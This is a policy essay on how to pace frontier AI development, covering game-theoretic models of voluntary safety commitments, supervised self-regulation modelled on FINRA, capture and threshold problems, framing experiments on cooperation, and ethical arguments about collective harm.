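Some researchers think compulsory rules can do harm when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies a scheme in which developers choose whether to make a safety promise, and face sanctions only if they break it.

Two teams race for a prize worth B. A safe team needs W years to finish, on average. An unsafe team works s times as fast but has only a probability p of avoiding a disaster, in which it loses everything. The original model also includes a cost of safety and some income along the way, but both are small beside the prize. Without them, the average payoffs per year are:

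both safe = B / 2W

both unsafe = p × s × B / 2W

unsafe against a safe rival = p × s × B / W

safe against an unsafe rival = 0

For example, let the prize be 100, let a safe team need two years, and let an unsafe team work twice as fast.

| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25 | 35 | 70 | 0 |
| 60% | 25 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
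| 90% | 25 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

When the chance of disaster is 60 per cent, the teams are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a penalty for unsafe work would help them both. At 90 per cent, safe work tends to spread without a penalty because teams copy whoever does well. At 30 per cent, both teams gain by taking the risk, so a penalty would reduce each team's payoff from 35 to 25. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. With these numbers, over-regulation is a danger whenever the chance of disaster is below 50 per cent (1 − 1/s). Individual and joint interests conflict when the chance is between 50 and 83 per cent (1 − 1/(3s)).

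The paper then gives the teams the option to promise each other to be safe. The promise takes effect only if both agree, and making it has a small cost. The paper compares five strategies.

| Strategy | Promises? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Yes | Safe if the rival promises too, otherwise unsafe |
| Punishing | Yes | The same, but also punishes a rival that cheats |
| Cheating | Yes | Promises, then works unsafely |
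| Openly unsafe | No | Always unsafe |
| Always safe | No | Safe whatever the rival does |

Either the rival or an outside institution can punish a cheating team by slowing it down, though a rival that does so also loses some speed. In the 60 per cent case, a team gets 40 by cheating a trusting rival and 25 by keeping its word, so the punishment has to take away more than 15. A team that refuses to promise gets only 20, because its rival then works unsafely too. With a large enough punishment, both teams therefore do best to promise and comply. In the 30 per cent case, they can decline to promise and take the risk openly, without penalty.

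Han and colleagues found that this arrangement avoided over-regulation in low-risk races and produced more safety in the dilemma than punishment alone. The promises worked only when they were enforced. The arrangement also suits a regulator that doesn't know how risky a technology is, because the companies sort themselves.

What counts as over-regulation depends on who bears the harm, though. In the model, a disaster wipes out the unsafe team's winnings but does not harm outsiders. In the 30 per cent case, two unsafe teams together gain 20 a year more than two safe ones. If a disaster with that probability also did more than 67 of harm to the public, which is less than the prize, everyone would be better off overall with safe teams, but the teams would still decline to promise. The freedom to stay out of the scheme is therefore a serious defect for catastrophic risks.

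The authors also assume that each team is either always safe or always unsafe, and that cheating is discovered. They focus on two teams. In the original version of the model, the conditions under which safety spreads by itself disappear as more teams join. Since there are several developers at the frontier, this is a reason to rely less on voluntary entry. Direct promises between competitors would also raise the same antitrust problems as any private agreement to slow down.

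### Supervised self-regulation

A model from American finance keeps much of the industry's expertise but makes membership compulsory. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects the firms, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. Almost every firm that trades securities with the public has to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can review its penalties.

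Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes something similar for AI. Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency. Safety researchers on loan from the companies would help technical committees write audit rules. Member companies would fund the organisation, so it could pay market salaries, which government agencies usually can't. It could require safety work before release, such as having outside experts try to break a model's safeguards.

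Bear Stearns and its rivals could withdraw from the SEC's voluntary programme, but a brokerage firm that leaves FINRA generally has to stop doing business with the public. Mark's scheme also resembles INPO in that both borrow staff and have a public authority behind them.

The supervisor needs enough power to overrule the members. For much of its history, the New York Stock Exchange regulated its own members and fixed the commissions they charged. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that SEC oversight protected this price-fixing from antitrust law. An AI organisation could similarly gain legal protection for rules that suit its members. FINRA's bylaws reduce this danger by requiring more public members than industry members on its board. Mark's board should have the same rule, because otherwise companies could outvote the people meant to restrain them.

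An AI version would also need an agency with powers like the SEC's. Both Amodei and OpenAI favour the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, as the main federal body. CAISI tests models and develops standards but has no power to license or punish developers. Congress would have to give it that power or choose another agency.

### Would the largest companies write the rules?

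Critics across the political spectrum suspect that Amodei's proposed rules would serve Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial races make AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Hot Air reproduces a social media post speculating that Anthropic had missed its schedule and wanted rivals to wait. These accounts of Anthropic's position conflict, but a company in either position would have a reason to want rules that suited it, and Stanciuc observes that companies asking for regulation usually want a particular kind.

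Hot Air also argues that Anthropic and its allies have built or funded most of the organisations capable of evaluating frontier models, so the "independent" evaluators would be Anthropic's associates. The post's more personal claims are little more than gossip, but the concern about a small pool of experts is legitimate. The best remedy is for a public agency to select and pay the evaluators, and to require them to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job at a company they have inspected. Amodei's proposal allows for evaluators who come directly from the government.

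Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who would control it. A president could use the power to block models to punish a company that had criticised him. Amodei raised this problem in June, when he wanted to limit the power to four specific dangers and protect it from political favouritism. A right of appeal to a court, with published reasons for every decision, would help make that protection effective.

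Companies have influence even without regulation. Lehane points out that frontier laboratories already largely set their own rules, and Mark points out that they lobby in private. The content of a rule matters more than who asked for it. A costly audit can protect large companies from small ones, but a waiting period for the most capable models restricts the leading company most. Amodei's speed limit therefore gives less reason to suspect self-interest than his other requests do, provided that its threshold rises as the most capable models improve.

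### Small companies and open models

If complying with a law costs every developer $20m a year, a company with $20bn in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of its revenue on compliance. A start-up with $50m in revenue would spend 40 per cent and probably close. The California and New York laws deal with this by placing their main duties on developers with revenue above $500m, for which the same cost is less than 4 per cent of revenue.

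Amodei says that the regulation Anthropic supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Hot Air disputes this, reporting that sample legislation from Anthropic's lobbyists used a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations when frontier models already take about 10²⁷. Such a law could cover a model that used about 1 per cent of the computing power of a frontier model. If the report is accurate, the threshold was too low for a law about the frontier, though a revenue test could still exempt small companies.

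Open-weight models are harder to accommodate. Lehane doesn't want frontier safety to become "open-weights policy by another name", and says most open models compete on cost and control, well behind the frontier. Exempting those models does little harm. But Hot Air cites an index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra. A model that close may have many of the same dangerous abilities.

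The law should regulate an open model according to what it can do, and require testing before its weights become public. This burden would be heavier than the one on a closed model, because the developer cannot add safeguards after release. It is also difficult to impose on a foreign company that posts the weights online. An American law could forbid domestic businesses to host or sell such a model, but determined users would still find it.

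### What regulators don't know

Regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about a complicated industry. Amodei acknowledges this problem and connects it with the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to control them easily. He says this is why Anthropic supported only transparency laws at first, because a more ambitious law in 2023 or 2024 might have required pointless paperwork while missing the most serious risks.

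Embedded evaluators and staff on loan would narrow the gap in knowledge between officials and companies, but they can't supply knowledge that nobody has. In an essay that Common Dreams describes, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Reviewing models one at a time could then give companies official approval to continue dangerously.

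An imperfect test can still be worth using if the harm is great enough. Suppose that 5 of every 100 frontier models are dangerous, and that a test catches 70 per cent of these but also fails 10 per cent of the safe ones. If the government blocks every model that fails, it will on average stop 3.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, and let 1.5 dangerous ones through. This is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does at least 2.7 times as much harm as blocking a safe one (9.5 ÷ 3.5). That is easily true of a model that could start a pandemic, but not of one that writes bad legal letters. The government's ignorance therefore justifies limiting its power to catastrophic risks, but not denying it that power altogether.

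The 1.5 dangerous models that pass are the strongest part of Westover and Sheffield's case. When a single release could be disastrous, a regulator might reasonably block any model that the company can't show to be safe. Given what we know today, that could amount to the long pause that Amodei rejects.

### Rules that age quickly

A fixed threshold for computing power goes out of date in two ways. If the computing power an ordinary developer can afford triples every year, a company that trains its models with 10²⁵ calculations today will pass a threshold of 10²⁶ in about two years, and a law written for frontier developers will begin to cover it. If better methods also triple training efficiency each year, a developer will by then be able to match today's 10²⁶ model with 10²⁵ calculations, and the law will not cover the new model even though it is just as dangerous.

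Thresholds based on a model's tested abilities stay useful for longer than those based on computing power, and OpenAI wants national rules of this kind. They are harder to apply, though, because a developer can calculate how much computing power training will use in advance but may not know what a model can do until it exists. A practical law could use computing power to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which safeguards they need.

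The law also needs a way to update its numbers. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, but the legislature still has to pass them. Amodei would let an agency extend the speed limit on its own, which is faster but gives officials more power that they could misuse. Congress could limit that power by making each extension expire after, say, a year unless the agency justified it again with new evidence.

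## Does the framing change how people behave and who is held responsible?

How people describe restraint could change what companies do even if the law stays the same. A company may expect its rivals to race if everyone talks about a race, and to hold back if everyone talks about a joint effort. Researchers have tested a small version of this idea by giving the same game two different names.

### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

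In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had 48 male college students in the United States play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money. The researchers called it the "Wall Street Game" for some players and the "Community Game" for others, but the rules and payments were identical. Players cooperated about a third of the time in the Wall Street Game and about two thirds in the Community Game.

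The researchers had picked students whom acquaintances considered especially likely to cooperate or to defect. These reputations did not predict who would cooperate. A second experiment, with 40 Israeli trainee pilots, gave similar results, although the pilots' instructors had not expected the name to matter.

This is a reason not to rely too much on a company's reputation for being careful, since its circumstances may matter more. But an acquaintance's guess about how a student will play an unfamiliar game is weak evidence. A company's record of delays and withdrawn promises is a better guide to what it will do next.

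Later experiments gave mixed results. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) reviews 11 of them and finds that a game's name matters less in larger groups. None of the studies that compared a name with a neutral description found a significant difference. The paper also reports a new experiment with 188 people in Zurich. They contributed more over ten rounds when the game was called the Community Game than when it was called the Wall Street Game, but the name made no clear difference to a one-off contribution.

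In *Social Framing Effects*, Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) asked why a game's name would affect how people play it. The name might change players' preferences, by making them care more about each other, or their beliefs, by making them expect more cooperation. Swedish students each chose once whether to cooperate. Each player got 50 kronor if both cooperated and 20 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got 5 and the other got 80 (about $11). When the game was called the "Stock Market Game", 26 per cent cooperated, compared with 45 per cent when it was called the "Community Game".

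The name made almost no difference in another version, where a computer chose for the second player and cooperated as often as real players had. It still made none when the second player could see what the first had chosen, so a wish to look generous doesn't seem to explain the original result.

Finally, the researchers let one player move first and the other respond. Second movers didn't have to guess what their partner would do, and the name had no significant effect on them. If the name made people more generous, it should have affected second movers too, so it probably works by changing what players expect their partner to do. The test isn't conclusive, though. All 272 students came from a business school where the original gap had been only 14 percentage points, and a test of that size could easily have missed a gap that small.

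*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found the opposite result but supports the same explanation. Participants contributed more when the researchers called the game the Wall Street game, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for what players expected of each other. The same name can apparently encourage or discourage cooperation, depending on the expectations it creates.

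### People who cooperate if others do

Expectations matter because many people prefer to cooperate only when others do. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured this preference directly. They put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a shared project:

payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × the group's total contributions

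A student who contributes a token loses 0.6 on balance, but the group as a whole gains 0.6. If everyone contributes everything, each student gets 32. A student who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything gets 44.

Each student wrote down how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Thirteen students, or about 30 per cent, gave nothing whatever the others gave. Six raised their contributions until the others were giving about half their tokens, then gave less, and the remaining three fit none of these patterns. Herrmann and Thöni (2009) repeated Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment in Russia and found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of other types.

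Most conditional cooperators gave slightly less than the others did, which helps explain why cooperation usually declines when people play such games repeatedly. In a group with one free rider, suppose the other three people each give 90 per cent of the average they saw from the other members in the last round. If those three start by giving 10 tokens each, each sees an average of 6.7 and gives 6 in the next round. They then give 3.6, then 2.2, and cooperation collapses even though three of the four would have liked it to continue.

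Cooperation among AI developers could decline in the same way. One company that never slows down lowers the average level of caution that the others try to match, and each company may overrate its own precautions. Penalizing free riders would stop the decline more reliably than describing the problem in friendlier terms.

Students playing for a few dollars are a poor guide to companies with billions at stake, but people do sometimes cooperate when the stakes are large. *A Public Dilemma* analyses a television show in which contestants played a prisoner's dilemma for much larger prizes and cooperated 40 per cent of the time. Contestants who promised to cooperate were more likely to do so, but their opponents' choices didn't depend on whether they had promised. If executives also ignore useful promises, public commitments will reassure rivals less than they should.

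Companies also have boards, lawyers and financial forecasts, so a new name for restraint is unlikely to change what they think a delay will cost. The experiments are more useful for understanding expectations. Students knew exactly what each choice would pay, but an AI company has to guess both the payoffs and its rivals' intentions, so other people's descriptions can influence it more. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* mentions an early experiment in which people cooperated more when researchers described a game as international negotiations than when they described it as economic bargaining. This seems relevant to relations between the United States and China.

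### Can talk of a race create one?

Politicians and executives often describe AI development as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh consider the risks of both this language and an actual race. They accept that the language partly reflects real competition, such as companies' pursuit of scarce researchers. But they warn of corner-cutting on safety and a greater risk of conflict, and look for descriptions of AI that would encourage collaboration.

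In an assurance game, talk of a race can start one, because each government can cite the other's talk as a reason to race. The Cold War shows how expensive a mistake about a rival can be. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president partly on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence believed the Soviets had no more than 25 launchers for these missiles, but Kennedy's government still greatly expanded the American missile force.

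Governments could misjudge AI even more easily than planes or missiles. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. They think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke a race that it might lose, or that might lead to war or to humanity losing control of AI. They recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with others.

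Some critics consider the race largely imaginary. According to a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the story of a race between the United States and China began as "a fiction" and in important respects remains one. The real race to human-level AI, on this view, is mostly between American companies, and many people who warn about China stand to gain from more investment and lighter regulation. Calling the race a fiction is too strong for 2026, when Chinese developers are only months behind and trying to catch up. The possible gains are a good reason to check who benefits from a warning, but people who benefit can still be right about China.

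American politicians use the AI race with China to argue against regulation, an argument that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. Cruz might have opposed those rules anyway, so his remark doesn't prove that the race changed his mind. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) claims more broadly that a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely, whether the race is real or only a story. That is plausible, but none of these works measures how much the language of a race has sped up development.

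Supporters of pacing can also accidentally lower expectations of restraint. Commenting on a letter that asked for coordination, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop, but a rival could equally read his remark as a forecast that everyone would race. That rival would have better reason to expect restraint if it learned that a company had delayed a model without waiting for anyone else.

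### "Our restraint would make no difference"

A company that expects its rivals to race may conclude that it does nothing wrong by racing too. Its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If we hold back a dangerous model, a rival will soon release one that is just as dangerous.
2. The public will therefore suffer the same harm whatever we do.
3. An act is not wrong because of a harm that people would have suffered anyway.
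4. So we do nothing wrong by releasing the model.

The first premise may be true of a company whose rival has announced a similar model for next week. It is less plausible for the leading developer, because nobody can replace its model until another company catches up.

The second premise doesn't follow from the first, because another dangerous model usually adds to the danger. If five developers each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and one of them stops, the total risk falls from 4.9 to 3.9 per cent, even if the other four carry on as before.

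The premise is more convincing when a single release does most of the damage. If one company publishes the weights of a model that can disable hospital computers, a second such model may add little. But a company can rarely be sure that a rival will go ahead. If its delay has a one in ten chance of giving hospitals another month to repair their software, and that month would prevent $5bn of damage, the delay is worth an expected $500m to the public.

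Many people seem tempted by the excuse that their own restraint would make no difference. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Falk, Neuber and Szech offered people money if they agreed to the killing of a laboratory mouse. Some people decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight, and the experimenters killed eight mice if even one member took the money. People were more likely to take it in the groups, mainly because they thought their own refusal was unlikely to matter. That belief was reasonable, because if each of the other seven refuses with a probability of one half, an eighth refusal saves the mice less than 1 per cent of the time.

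The philosopher Derek Parfit attacked the third premise in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom torments one victim by turning a switch a thousand times. Each turn adds too little pain for the victim to notice. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer the same agony, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought that each torturer still acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people.

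An AI company's excuse is slightly different because it claims that a rival would replace its contribution completely, whereas the victims would suffer a tiny bit less if one torturer refused. In a closer example from Parfit, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, yet together they killed him. Parfit attributes such a harm to the smallest group whose members would have prevented it by all acting differently. If every frontier developer would have released a model that causes a disaster, that group could include all of them.

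Parfit also treated shared benefits and shared harms differently. He thought people ought to contribute to a shared benefit when they believe enough others will do so. When people cause harm together, believing that enough others will take part helps make it wrong to join in. So a company that describes restraint as a contribution to a public good can say its duty hasn't begun, because its rivals aren't contributing. If it is instead helping to endanger the public, knowing that its rivals are doing the same counts against it.

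The description should fit the facts. A company that declines to publish its safety research is withholding a benefit, while one that runs agents it can't contain is endangering people, even if its restraint would be called a public good.

Shelly Kagan does not accept Parfit's answer. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), he argues that the expected consequences of a single act are enough to explain why taking part in a collective harm is wrong. On that view, a company would have a good excuse for not showing restraint if it could be certain that its restraint would achieve nothing, but it hardly ever has that certainty.

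Walter Sinnott-Armstrong comes closer to accepting the third premise. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), he argues that driving an inefficient car for fun on a Sunday afternoon isn't wrong, even though climate change is a serious problem that governments have to solve. A frontier developer can't use much of this defence, because the driver is one of more than a billion, while fewer than ten companies lead in AI and each can change the level of danger by itself. Sinnott-Armstrong also thinks that individuals, including the driver, may have a duty to get governments to act.

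### Three different duties

People who say that a company should stop may have different duties in mind.

| Duty | When it applies | How a company could breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop alone | Its own work endangers people whatever its rivals do | It keeps running agents that it can't contain |
| Stop if others do | A delay protects people only if rivals delay too | It carries on after its rivals have verifiably stopped |
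| Help build an agreement | Joint restraint would protect people, and the company can make it more likely | It lobbies against common rules, then cites their absence as an excuse |

The excuse that others won't stop is strongest when one company is asked to delay for a long time. It is weaker when a company is asked to contain dangerous agents, because containment protects people even if rivals are careless. It hardly weakens the duty to help build an agreement, because an agreement is necessary precisely when other companies won't stop. Anthropic's argument in February that careless rivals would set the pace therefore gave the company a stronger duty to work for rules that bind those rivals.

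A company gives up much less by helping to build an agreement than by stopping. It can support a bill, let inspectors examine its systems, or state in advance what evidence would persuade it that its rivals had stopped. It should also say which rivals have to stop, because a company that waits for every developer in the world will never have to act.

In *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013), Elizabeth Cripps similarly distinguishes between doing what a fair joint scheme would require and trying to create one, and gives priority to the second. Her view suits problems that individuals can hardly affect alone, but for AI companies, working for an agreement shouldn't replace direct precautions. The subscribers who sued in September fear that collective restraint will replace individual accountability, but a company can have a duty to take part in collective restraint and still be accountable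 for its own conduct.

### When praise for one company weakens the case for a law

Treating restraint as individual virtue carries the opposite danger. If people believe that good companies will keep them safe, they may see less need for regulation.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports experiments with American voters, environmental activists and government officials. When companies adopted fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes, all three groups became less inclined to seek stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

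If the same is true of AI, the White House Accord may weaken support for a law more than Anthropic's delay does. Six large companies signed the Accord together, so people could conclude that the industry has dealt with the problem. When one company delays alone, people can still see that its rivals haven't.

A modest measure can also give people false hope of an easy solution. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found that people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a policy of enrolling households in green electricity by default. Telling people how little the default would achieve helped remove the effect. News reports about a voluntary AI safeguard could help prevent similar false hope by explaining which risks it doesn't address.

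More encouragingly, *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) found that drawing attention to people's own environmentally friendly behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. But hearing that a company has taken care of a problem may affect people differently from acting themselves.

Voluntary action can also make a law easier to pass by showing that its requirements are practical. California could require developers to publish safety frameworks partly because several had already written them. A careful company also has a commercial reason to support such a law, since its rivals would then face the same costs. In 1986 DuPont, a leading maker of the CFCs that damage the ozone layer, endorsed international limits, which would help create a market for the substitutes it could sell. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol the next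 year.

Voluntary restraint has sometimes replaced legislation and sometimes led to government rules. Video game companies wanted to keep the government out, and Senator Lieberman agreed to drop his bill once they had their own ratings. The biologists had asked a public agency to take over, and their voluntary pause led to official guidelines. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both asked Congress for binding rules, so their voluntary steps may weaken support for a law less than those of a company that presents voluntary steps as enough.

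Without common rules, the careful company also bears the cost of its caution. Suppose three companies have equal market shares, and each customer creates 1 unit of public risk at the careful company and 3 units at the other two. The average risk per customer is about 2.3 units. If the careful company's products then fall behind and half its customers leave for its rivals, the average rises to about 2.7, and the company loses half its sales along with half the protection it was giving the public. A law that held all three companies to the careful company's standard would reduce the average to 1.

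### Should an interested company set the pace?

Karpf thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but objects to letting him decide how the industry should slow down. He argues that Amodei puts commercial ambition first, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf expects Anthropic to propose rules that benefit it and revise them when they get in its way.

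Embedded evaluators are one of Karpf's main examples. Supervisors can work effectively inside banks because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a company invites have no such power. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn a fifth as much as the employees they work beside, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn the same, he thinks the money will come from people who have invested heavily in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

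Karpf also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has since given some reason to be less pessimistic. In November it publicly questioned Anthropic's view that its own models had not crossed an important threshold, but it still had no power to make Anthropic act on the disagreement.

Alberto, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge newsletter, defends Amodei's sincerity. He points out that Amodei called for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it, and that a chief executive who has to satisfy investors can also care about other things. This is a fair answer to people who dismiss the essay as marketing, but it doesn't address Karpf's view that commercial incentives can distort a sincere person's judgement.

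The strongest reply to Karpf's objection is that Anthropic can slow its own models without setting rules for other companies. A company decides when to train and release its models, and a useful delay is just as useful whatever the company's motives. The objection is much stronger when the company tries to choose its rivals' limits or its own inspectors. A public authority should make those decisions, after hearing from the companies they would hurt.

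Amodei moved towards this position in November, two months after Karpf wrote, by asking for evaluators with a legal right of access and for government power to block models. Congress could accept the general plan and change any part that favours Anthropic. Regulators needn't wait for Congress. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, who says the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. But if no public authority is willing to act, refusing to let companies with a stake in the outcome slow themselves down would leave the same companies in control, with less restraint.
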